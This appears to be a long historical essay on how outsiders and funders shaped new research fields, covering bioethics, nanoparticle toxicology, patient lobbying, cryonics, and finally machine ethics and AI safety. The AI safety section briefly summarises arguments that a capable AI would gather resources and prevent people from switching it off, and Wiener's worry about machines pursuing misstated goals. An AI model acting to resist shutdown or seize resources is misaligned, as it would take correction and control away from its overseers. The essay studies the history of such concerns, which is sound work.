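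Medical schools changed just as quickly. In a 1972 survey of 102 American schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and fifteen taught no ethics at all. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in the first two years. Teachers now needed a textbook, and doctors had not written one because nobody had been buying them. They used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, so a generation of doctors learned the subject in terms set by outsiders.

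Government sped up some of the changes even more. In 1983 only 4.3 percent of larger hospitals in a national survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and two years later the figure was 60 percent. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, had opposed the idea.

Foundations paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation and John D. Rockefeller III helped to start the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute, in 1969. The Kennedy Foundation paid for teaching programmes at Harvard and Wisconsin and, in 1971, for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The Russell Sage Foundation backed a smaller society, and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, also contributed.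 Muehlhauser puts the total at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, which is very little for a change on this scale.

He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money. Fox and Swazey, whose history of bioethics he quotes, think it would probably have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. It is hard to tell which view is right. Judges and commissions would still have needed advice, but perhaps their advisers would not have spent a decade on the subject.

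The outsiders also had help from inside medicine. Willard Gaylin, one of the two founders of the Hastings Center, was a psychiatrist, and André Hellegers, who founded the Kennedy Institute, was an obstetrician. Scientists at conferences in the early 1960s had admitted that the new medicine worried them. A few doctors saw the problem early, as a few geneticists had with mutagens, but the profession's main organisation did not address it.

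### Baker's comparison with Europe

In his 2013 book *Before Bioethics*, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, Baker offers an explanation for why this happened in the United States when the new treatments were just as disruptive in Europe. From 1903 to the 1970s, the AMA left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles alone. Baker thinks this created a vacuum of moral authority, and that American officials turned to bioethicists to fill it.

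European medical societies had kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities. In Britain, the National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Bioethicists had little say in either decision.

The comparison is good evidence that new technology does not bring in outside experts by itself, since doctors on both sides of the Atlantic had the same machines. It is weaker evidence that the AMA's silence explains the difference. The United States also had rich private foundations, no national health service, and courts willing to rule on medical decisions. Two or three countries are too few to separate these explanations.

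Baker also compares who had authority, not how well they used it. A profession can keep control of a problem without studying it adequately. British doctors kept control of the dialysis question, and as a result older patients went without treatment and the public never discussed the question.

### The alarm over nanoparticles

Nanoparticles are less than 100 nanometres across, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. Some materials behave differently at this size. Zinc oxide, the white paste on a lifeguard's nose, becomes transparent, so companies began putting zinc oxide nanoparticles in sunscreen. Regulators did not test the nanoparticle form of a substance if they had already approved the ordinary form.

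In 2002 the ETC Group, a Canadian advocacy organisation that had earlier campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) relies mostly on what scientists had said that March at an EPA meeting. Barbara Karn, who directed the agency's nanotechnology research, had invited researchers from Rice University to discuss possible harms. They reported that nanoparticles could enter living cells and build up in the livers of laboratory animals. One of them, the engineer Mark Wiesner, wondered whether carbon nanotubes (tiny, very strong cylinders of carbon) might be "the next asbestos". Scientists and a government official had therefore raised the question before the campaigners publicised it.

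ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) quotes Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice centre, as "stunned" to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials in a field with more than 12,000 citations a year. Her own centre did not do toxicology either. The first three toxicity studies of carbon nanotubes reached different conclusions. Researchers in Warsaw thought the tubes were unlikely to be a health risk, a NASA team found them more toxic than quartz dust, which causes a fatal lung disease, and a DuPont laboratory found them less toxic than quartz. All three teams put the tubes directly into the animals' airways instead of letting the animals breathe them in, and none looked for effects beyond the lungs.

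Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, commissioned an independent study of nanotechnology in 2003, a member of its working group recalled in Physics World. The resulting report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles was needed immediately. It advised people to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known. The month the report was published, the ETC Group remarked that Europeans and North Americans were now openly discussing risks that had been hard to raise a year earlier, according to *Nanotech* (2004).

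In 2006 Andrew Maynard, a physicist at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, published a research plan in Nature with thirteen colleagues. They set five challenges with deadlines, including instruments to measure people's exposure, reliable tests of toxicity and models that could predict harm. The colleagues included Colvin and several toxicologists who had been studying small particles for years.

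US government spending on nanotechnology safety grew more slowly than discussion of the risks. The table shows the share of the federal nanotechnology budget that went to health, safety and the environment. The amounts in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Budget year | Total budget | Share for health, safety and environment | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $710 million | 2.9% | $21 million |
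| 2006 | $1.3 billion | 3.7% | $48 million |
| 2016 (proposed) | $1.5 billion | 7% | $105 million |

The 2003 figures come from the ETC Group. Its 2.9 percent includes environmental uses of nanotechnology, such as cleaning up pollution, so the share for risks was smaller. The 2006 share comes from a National Research Council report described in EHS Today's *Official*, and the 2006 total comes from the White House. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the federal spending, reported the 2016 share and said that related work brought it above 10 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* gives the 2016 total.

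Over thirteen years, the share more than doubled and the amount grew about fivefold. These figures don't show whether $105 million was enough, or how much of the increase campaigners caused. The share had hardly changed by 2006, four years after the first call for a moratorium, and the National Research Council was still saying that the research needed to speed up.

### Had toxicologists already begun?

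Toxicologists had been studying particles of this size, which they called ultrafine particles, for at least a decade. Most came from engines and other combustion. Donaldson and Seaton (2012), in *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles*, describe how other researchers found that such particles were unexpectedly toxic. In 1994 Donaldson, Seaton and two colleagues worked out a hypothesis that tiny particles inflame the lungs and the inflammation makes blood clot more easily, which would explain why people have more heart attacks when the air is polluted. A large research effort followed. Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2005), in *Nanotoxicology*, likewise present the new field as an extension of this older work.

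Colvin's complaint was still fair, because very few people had tested the new engineered materials. But the methods, the reference particles and the main reasons for concern already existed. *Toxicology as a nanoscience* (Kurath and Maasen, 2006) quotes a German toxicologist as saying "we have always been 'nano'". Toxicologists also helped write the documents that called for more of their research. Seaton sat on the Royal Society's working group, and he and Donaldson both signed Maynard's article.

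The main change after 2002 was in funding. Kurath and Maasen interviewed fifteen leading scientists in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States. One said that writing "nano" in a grant application made success much more likely than writing "ultrafine". Another said that the European Union supported ultrafine research less once "nano" appeared, so the scientist's group began to apply for nano funding instead. Some of the new field was therefore old research under a name that attracted more funding, which is a reason to distrust counts of nanosafety papers.

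The shift may also have had a downside. Exhaust particles were already harming people, and one of the German toxicologists estimated that they affected 4,000 to 10,000 people a year in Germany. Researchers knew of no one who had been made ill by manufactured nanoparticles. If the new money drew researchers away from exhaust, outsiders had moved them from a known danger to a possible one. It isn't clear how much this happened, because many groups studied both and used what they learned about one to understand the other.

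Donaldson and Seaton make a strong case for the shift. Toxicologists had usually studied a dust only after it made workers sick, as with quartz, coal and asbestos. With manufactured nanoparticles, toxicologists were looking for disease before there were any patients, which Donaldson and Seaton thought better than waiting to "count bodies". They also warned of false alarms if people were never exposed to significant amounts of the particles. Some findings on carbon nanotubes did influence workplace standards.

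Outsiders can increase the amount of research much faster than its quality. Money drew in many newcomers, and Donaldson and Seaton wrote their history partly because they suspected that the newcomers did not know the earlier work. That could help explain why Krug found so many poor studies among the 10,000 or more published by 2014.

They also did little about the problem of credit. One toxicologist told Kurath and Maasen that a group that tests ten substances and finds them all harmless has spent five years without publishing anything. His highest ambition was to publish a safety study in Nature.

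Outsiders probably made this research happen sooner and on a larger scale. Toxicologists would almost certainly have tested manufactured nanoparticles eventually. They had the tools, and the NASA team began its nanotube study in the same year as the ETC Group's first call. The opportunity model explains why toxicologists were ready to do the work, but at least part of the funding came from outside pressure.

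### Patients who lobby Congress

Bioethics and nanotoxicology each developed only once, so nobody can say exactly how much outsiders mattered. Disease research allows a better estimate because there are hundreds of diseases, and advocates lobby much more for some than for others.

Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008. For each disease and year, they recorded how much patient groups and other charities spent on lobbying, how much new NIH grant money the disease received, and how often Congress mentioned it in the reports that accompany spending bills. These mentions, called "soft earmarks", urge the NIH to support research on a disease but don't order it to. They compared each disease with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between diseases, such as how common they are or how easy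 they are to study. They also adjusted for changes in deaths and in scientific publications.

Hegde and Sampat found that when groups spent more on lobbying for a disease, Congress mentioned it more often the next year. Doubling the spending was associated with about 0.17 more mentions. More mentions were followed by more grant money the next year, but only through calls for research on a particular subject, the kind Myers used to measure what it costs to move scientists to a new topic. Grants for projects that scientists proposed themselves showed no clear change. Once Hegde and Sampat accounted for the mentions, lobbying had no further connection with grants, as one would expect if lobbying works through Congress.

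Lobbying had a modest overall effect on NIH funding. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* estimates the effect at 3 to 15 percent of the agency's new spending on rare diseases. Targeted calls made up less than a third of NIH grants, so lobbyists could not influence most of the money.

Hegde and Sampat did not assign lobbying at random, so lobbying and funding may rise together for another reason. If researchers find the gene behind a disease, for example, its patients' association may hire a lobbyist and the NIH may issue a call for grant applications, both in response to the discovery. Controlling for publications addresses part of this problem, but probably not all of it. The study also measures grants, and more grants for a disease do not guarantee better treatment.

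Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying did less to distort science in favour of well-organised patients than critics fear. Lobbying rose with the number of deaths from a disease, and it was more likely to be associated with new funding where scientists had promising leads. Lobbyists may therefore have been giving Congress and the NIH useful information.

Rachel Kahn Best, then a fellow at the University of Michigan, studied 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 and found that those with strong advocacy organisations received millions of dollars more than others (Medical Xpress, 2012). Advocates also changed how Congress judged claims for funding. In 1984 a breast cancer campaigner complained that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Others copied this kind of argument, and the Los Angeles Times (2012) reports that funding came to follow mortality more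 closely.

This is a surprisingly good result for a contest between interest groups. Each group wanted more for itself, but together they pushed the government towards using mortality as a standard, which does not depend on who lobbies best. Mortality is a crude standard, though, because it ignores diseases that disable people without killing them, and it can't help with a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

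### Publicity that made enemies

Outside advocacy can also make scientists more hostile to a subject. Muehlhauser found two likely examples, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after ordinary medicine has failed to save them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, is a proposal for machines called assemblers that would place atoms one by one and could build almost anything. Snodin and Kinniment studied it under the name "atomically precise manufacturing".

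Molecular nanotechnology has little to do with the nanoparticles in sunscreen. Its proposed assemblers don't exist, and many chemists doubt they ever could. People feared they would lead to "grey goo", in which self-copying machines spread out of control. The ETC Group distinguished the two technologies. In January 2003 it asked for a complete halt to research on molecular manufacturing but only a moratorium on commercial production of nanomaterials (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). Newspapers were less careful about the distinction. Kurath and Maasen trace the Royal Society's report partly to the publicity when the Prince of Wales took up grey goo. If they are right, fear of assemblers helped produce a sensible report on nanomaterials.

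Supporters of both cryonics and molecular nanotechnology wrote for the general public before doing much scientific work. They were also dismissive of scientists in the nearest established field, which was cryobiology for cryonics and chemistry for nanotechnology. Those scientists resented seeing speculative ideas get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

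According to a cryonics supporter's later account, the cryobiologists responded by changing the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, threatening to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, and urging the California board that regulates funeral directors to shut the cryonicists down. The supporter was one of the people they were fighting, so the details may be unfair to the cryobiologists.

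Drexler lost a public argument with Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, who argued that assemblers could not work and that talk of grey goo might frighten people and damage the whole field's reputation. Their exchange appeared in a chemistry magazine in December 2003. That month President Bush signed a law making the federal nanotechnology programme permanent. The programme funded chemistry and materials science and largely left out Drexler and his ideas.

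Muehlhauser is very unsure how much the hostility mattered. Both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful. Even if Drexler had been more polite, he would still have needed to show that an assembler could work.

The ETC Group, too, went to the public first, and it was rude about scientists, claiming that nobody had "bothered to find out" what nanoparticles do in the body. Toxicologists did not unite against it. They had a reason not to, since alarm about nanoparticles made their research more valuable, whereas alarm about assemblers threatened the chemists' reputation without benefiting them. The group also relied on what working scientists had already said. An advocate probably provokes less hostility when some respected members of the field share the concern and stand to gain from studying it.

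### What foundations can build

Muehlhauser's report covers eight fields and movements. His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods of building up a young field, and that those methods often work. For academic research, this means paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals.

Muehlhauser's typical case is American geriatrics, the medicine of old age. In the early 1980s the field had journals and textbooks but few doctors for an ageing population. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to support geriatrics, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for training, research and new centres. It also helped to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave all medical schools, even those without grants, a reason to teach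 the subject. Some projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation.

Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, grew with far less money. Between 1985 and 1989 the Olin Foundation and other conservative funders gave it at least $4.45 million, and centres at a few elite law schools made other schools want their own. An organiser named Henry Manne ran seminars for judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. The research was also unusually easy to start. A future dean of Chicago's law school compared it to knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat, and said he had earned tenure by pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Funders had found a topic on which newcomers could publish quickly. Under the opportunity model, funders should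 look for such topics, but few safety problems are as easy for newcomers.

Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, is another famous success of long-term funding. Muehlhauser doubts that others can copy it, because its ideas appealed to businesses and wealthy people who could afford to promote them. Safety research lacks this advantage, because its benefits are spread thinly over many people and the companies with the most to spend may dislike the results.

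American environmentalism succeeded with many small donors and a good deal of luck. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before they begin. Senator Henry Jackson devised the law, and the large environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with it. The assessment requirement was vaguely worded and nearly left out of the bill. Campaigners later realised they could sue agencies for missing or inadequate assessments, and judges read the law broadly enough to require fairly extensive research. A foundation grant could not have created such a large and permanent demand for studies of possible harm, though studies that an agency commissions to satisfy a court are not always good.

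Muehlhauser's choice of cases gives serious reasons to be careful with the claim that the obvious methods often work. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which was choosing how to spend its own money, and he picked cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI as the foundation saw it in 2016. He also looked for well-documented cases and drew candidates from collections of philanthropy's achievements. Failures, like the fields whose members never raised an alarm, leave few records, so his list could consist mostly of successes even if the obvious methods seldom worked.

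He says he looked at bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warns that his impressions may be wrong.

Of his eight cases, only cryonics and molecular nanotechnology clearly failed to grow, and he attributes their failure mainly to feasibility problems and bad relations with scientists in neighbouring fields. Neither is a case in which a funder spent heavily on a feasible topic, stayed on good terms with the relevant scientists, and still got no lasting field. Such cases surely exist, and a foundation could find some by reviewing its old grants, including those left out of its annual reports.

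## Who started machine ethics and AI safety

By 2018 AI safety had a research centre at Berkeley, tens of millions of dollars from philanthropists, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers. Three fairly separate groups had contributed to this. A few academics had worried since the 1960s about what machines might do. Advocates, most of whom did no AI research, had warned that very capable AI could be catastrophic. Computer scientists had worked, usually for other reasons, on technical problems that later turned out to matter for safety. People who start the history with the advocates tend to credit them with all of it.

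### Early warnings from inside

In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal Science that people might give a machine a goal that differed from what they really wanted, and might be too slow to stop it. One of his examples was a program that had learned to play draughts better than its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine only carries out its programmers' intentions. This hardly addressed Wiener's worry that programmers would express their intentions badly.

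Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs an even cleverer one, and so on. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Few researchers followed up either warning. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology that tries to be comprehensive for the years before 2000, lists mostly novels and films for the next two decades. One exception is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who discussed the difficulty of controlling machines smarter than people in a 1979 book. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington proposed a method for software agents to plan tasks while obeying rules about what they must not disturb and what they must put back afterwards. They described their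 paper as a call to arms, but it did not start a field.

So AI researchers did some safety research unprompted, but very little. The opportunity model explains this quite well. The programs of the time could barely do useful tasks, so nobody could test a method for controlling a powerful one, and a researcher who tried would have had few colleagues to cite the result.

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, was the first organised effort. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in AI Magazine in 1987. But according to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson reportedly credits the term to a 2000 essay by J. Storrs Hall. Hall had drawn on transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, so some ideas from outside AI research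 may have reached the academics through him.

Anderson, his colleague Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson presented a founding paper in 2004. A symposium followed in 2005 at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research. Its programme (AAAI, 2005) included papers on Asimov's laws of robotics and on a mobile robot that would follow utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone.

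The Andersons gave several reasons for their work on machine ethics: machines such as self-driving cars would soon be able to hurt people, programming ethics might expose mistakes in ethical theory, and the future of AI might depend on calming public fear. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that people should give up some dangerous technologies, and the Andersons offered machine ethics as a more realistic solution. They were therefore responding partly to alarm from outside the field, though nobody outside it had requested or funded their research.

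One of their early programs applied utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, it multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by how long it would last and how likely it was. It then added up the results for everyone and chose the action with the highest total. For example, a 0.8 chance of giving one person a mild pleasure of 1 for five days would add 4 to the total. The Andersons knew that such a program might sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. They moved on to systems that weigh several duties against each other, and built one that learned how to weigh them from examples of sound judgements in medical ethics.

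The symposium showed little interest in machines more intelligent than people. It rejected a paper on the ethics and politics of superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and offered him a poster instead. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that all but one of the papers about implementing ethics used logic, and that they ignored reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The rejection may have biased his view of the reviewers, but he was right that reinforcement learning would become important.

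The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines* (2008), the best-known book in the field, hoping to guide engineers in building "artificial moral agents". A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged that at least part of the book owed more to philosophy than to engineering. In a 2009 review, Bayesian Investor found it a mostly accurate survey but complacent about superhuman AI.

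Critics also complained that the book neglected the Singularity Institute, a small American charity that wanted to make future superhuman AI "friendly" to people. Wallach and Allen answered in a later chapter that two communities were working separately on machine safety because they had different expectations. Computer scientists saw many basic problems still to solve, while the institute expected superhuman systems fairly soon. Wallach and Allen thought the institute's proposed mathematics of stable goals would be valuable if anyone could produce it, and encouraged the two groups to work together. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) said more bluntly that he was sceptical that machines would suddenly surpass human intelligence.

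Machine ethics and AI safety researchers criticized each other. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) wrote that most machine ethics papers only argued about which traditional school of ethics to install in machines, and that the field ignored machines far more intelligent than humans. Much of this seems fair. Machine ethics had the aims of safety research, but it is hard to name a harm that its early papers prevented.

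### A panel to answer the futurists

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, asked a group of leading AI researchers to study the long-term future of their field. He explained in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he had felt AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. Under the charter AAAI published, the panel was to address the "myths and potential realities" of such anxieties.

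So outsiders prompted the panel, though probably not the Singularity Institute. The newspaper's account mentions Joy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and a new organisation called Singularity University, but not the institute. Kurzweil's books predicted that superhuman machines would bring long life and wealth.

The panel discussed the subject for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, deliberately imitating the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admit that the resemblance was limited. Biologists in 1975 had just paused some experiments because their science was moving so fast, while AI researchers openly described their own progress as rather disappointing.

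The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of AI. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But it thought more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted clearer definitions of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was.

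Other subgroups worried more about immediate problems, such as privacy, criminal use of AI and legal responsibility for a machine's mistakes. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic and left wanting to speak out about the vast amounts of data companies and others were collecting on people's lives. Outsiders' fears about superintelligence had indirectly made him more concerned about privacy.

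In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled that the panel wanted careful study but saw no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Until then, most planning and reasoning programs had worked only if someone gave them a description of the world.

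This is good evidence for a version of the self-correction model. The arguments about superintelligence had hardly changed, but researchers could now see evidence that AI could advance quickly. However, Selman lists "friendly AI by design" among the promising safeguards and credits it to Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's phrase, so the advocates evidently supplied some of the vocabulary.

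The panel's one lasting result was a programme at Stanford to study AI's effects for a century. Horvitz proposed it and Stanford accepted in June 2014, and it owed little to the advocates' later successes. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) includes safe behaviour in unfamiliar situations and loss of control among its topics. Horvitz wanted to study loss of control even if fears of it were unjustified, because research could show that they were unjustified.

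### The advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first set out to build superhuman AI and make it friendly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) discussed how to design a mind that would remain benevolent and stressed how much its psychology might differ from ours. Over the following years, the institute became more concerned with reducing the danger from AI that other people built. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and shifted from public outreach to mathematical research.

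Yudkowsky stated the outside-pressure model unusually clearly in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", that he doesn't expect this to change, and that MIRI should therefore do the work itself. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time and later wrote the history of early fields for Open Philanthropy, also took part in the discussion.

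The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom worked at Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in 2005. He was an academic but not an AI researcher, so he was only partly an outsider. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still have almost any goal. Gaining more resources and preventing people from switching it off would usually help the machine achieve its goal, whatever that was. If such a machine came to outperform people quickly, they might have no chance to correct a mistake, so researchers would need to find a reliable way to control it in advance.

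The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It brought advocates and AI researchers together. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Russell and Peter Norvig, who had written the field's standard textbook. The accompanying research agenda mentioned Horvitz's panel as a precedent. It covered ordinary problems such as verification, security and law as well as the control of superhuman machines, so a researcher could support it without accepting Bostrom's whole argument.

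Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. In the first round FLI chose 37 projects from about 300 applications and awarded them roughly $7 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre on AI strategy at Oxford and Cambridge, and MIRI got $250,000. Many of the other grants went to academics, including Russell, Wallach, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had sat on the 2008–09 panel.

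In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy for its first two years. The center put AI safety research inside a leading computer science department, where students could get doctorates in the subject. The table, drawn from *Timeline of AI safety*, lists this gift and other large ones up to the end of 2017.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
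|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI, for research grants | $10 million |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI, for research grants | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI | $5.6 million over two years |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | $2 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
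| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| December 2017 | Jaan Tallinn | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for grants to others | About $5 million |

Two-thirds of the Open Philanthropy money in the table went to OpenAI, then a non-profit, which was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe. The two university AI groups, at Berkeley and Montreal, together got less than a fifth.

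### Technical work with other origins

Some methods that safety researchers now use, such as inverse reinforcement learning, are older than these grants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the system looks for behaviour that maximises it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. They wanted to model how animals and people behave, such as which flowers a foraging bee chooses, and to teach machines tasks like driving, where good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify.

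Ng and Russell also found that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which matters for safety. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues adapted the method to the problem Wiener had raised. In their version, a person and a robot work together to satisfy the person's preferences, which only the person knows. Because the robot is uncertain about those preferences, it has a reason to watch, ask and defer. Russell had the method some fifteen years before he made it central to a safety programme.

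Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. They came from curiosity about how neural networks process images. Christian Szegedy and several colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, described them in image recognition in late 2013. Goodfellow has recounted that Szegedy was gradually changing a picture so that the network would classify it as something else, and expected the picture to start looking like the new object. Instead, the classification changed while the picture looked the same to a person. Other computer scientists had been studying how spammers evade email filters since at least 2004, which gave them a practical reason to work on similar attacks.

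Research on fairness had outside prompting from journalists rather than from people worried about superintelligence. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues discussed online advertising and cited a Wall Street Journal report about a company that used people's browsing data to decide which credit cards to show them. They proposed that a system should treat people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for the task. Julia Angwin, one of the journalists behind the report, later led ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicted whether defendants would commit more crimes. That investigation drew many more computer scientists to the subject.

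Researchers had at least two reasons to study interpretability, or how a system reaches its answers. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied it to improve image recognition. They wrote in 2013 that unless developers understood why networks work, they could improve them only by trial and error. They made pictures of what a network's layers respond to and used them to fix a leading model.

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana helped build systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of them learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the prediction to send them home might have killed some of them. The team decided not to use its most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana went on to develop accurate models that doctors can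 read.

Caruana's case supports the self-correction model, because he found the hazard in his own system and worked on it. Russell and Szegedy were pursuing interesting problems, as the opportunity model predicts. The advocates did not supply the original idea in any of the four lines of research.

### How much did the advocates influence researchers?

The advocates' ideas had clearly reached academic AI by 2009, when the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. But the citation doesn't show that the textbook's concern with safety came from the advocates, since the first edition, in 1995, had already ended by asking what would happen if AI succeeded. Russell has credited both sides. In 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that "we still have not solved it". They also praised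 *Superintelligence* for explaining why superintelligent AI could do great harm and why researchers should start work well in advance.

In April 2014, a few months before the book came out, Russell joined Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek in a newspaper article warning about superhuman AI, so the book can't have been what first persuaded him to speak out. But he still might not have spoken out without the advocates, because Tegmark was starting FLI at about that time, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been publishing for years.

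*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a better test, because it helped make AI safety respectable among people who train neural networks. Its six authors, three of them at Google, described accidents that a cleaning robot might cause, such as knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to. They presented these as ordinary engineering problems and mostly avoided discussing superintelligence. People who worried about superintelligence had nonetheless commented on the draft. The acknowledgements thank several people at Open Philanthropy and a researcher at MIRI, and one author, Paul Christiano, had an FLI grant.

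The advocates also helped particular people. Shane Legg received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and people familiar with the deal believed that Legg, his co-founder Demis Hassabis and two funders of AI safety, Tallinn and Peter Thiel, had influenced the decision. But one researcher who later worked on safety at OpenAI has said that he began working on safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and despite knowing about MIRI, whose approach he disliked. He later learned a great deal from Christiano, so he was not entirely independent of the advocates' circle.

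FLI and established AI researchers gave each other legitimacy. FLI's money and celebrity signatories made it easier for academics to work on safety, but the letter would have had little influence on AI researchers without people like Russell and Norvig. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015, called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on the risk. He had an obvious interest in saying so. In his slides, Selman dates the change in opinion to about the same time but attributes it mainly to progress in AI.

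The advocates' influence is easiest to see in funding. Russell could have continued his research on inverse reinforcement learning with ordinary grants, but he probably could not have founded a centre devoted to safety in 2016 without a donor who specifically wanted one. The effect of the grants to Veloso and Dietterich is harder to judge, because explaining a system's decisions and detecting its errors were already respectable topics.

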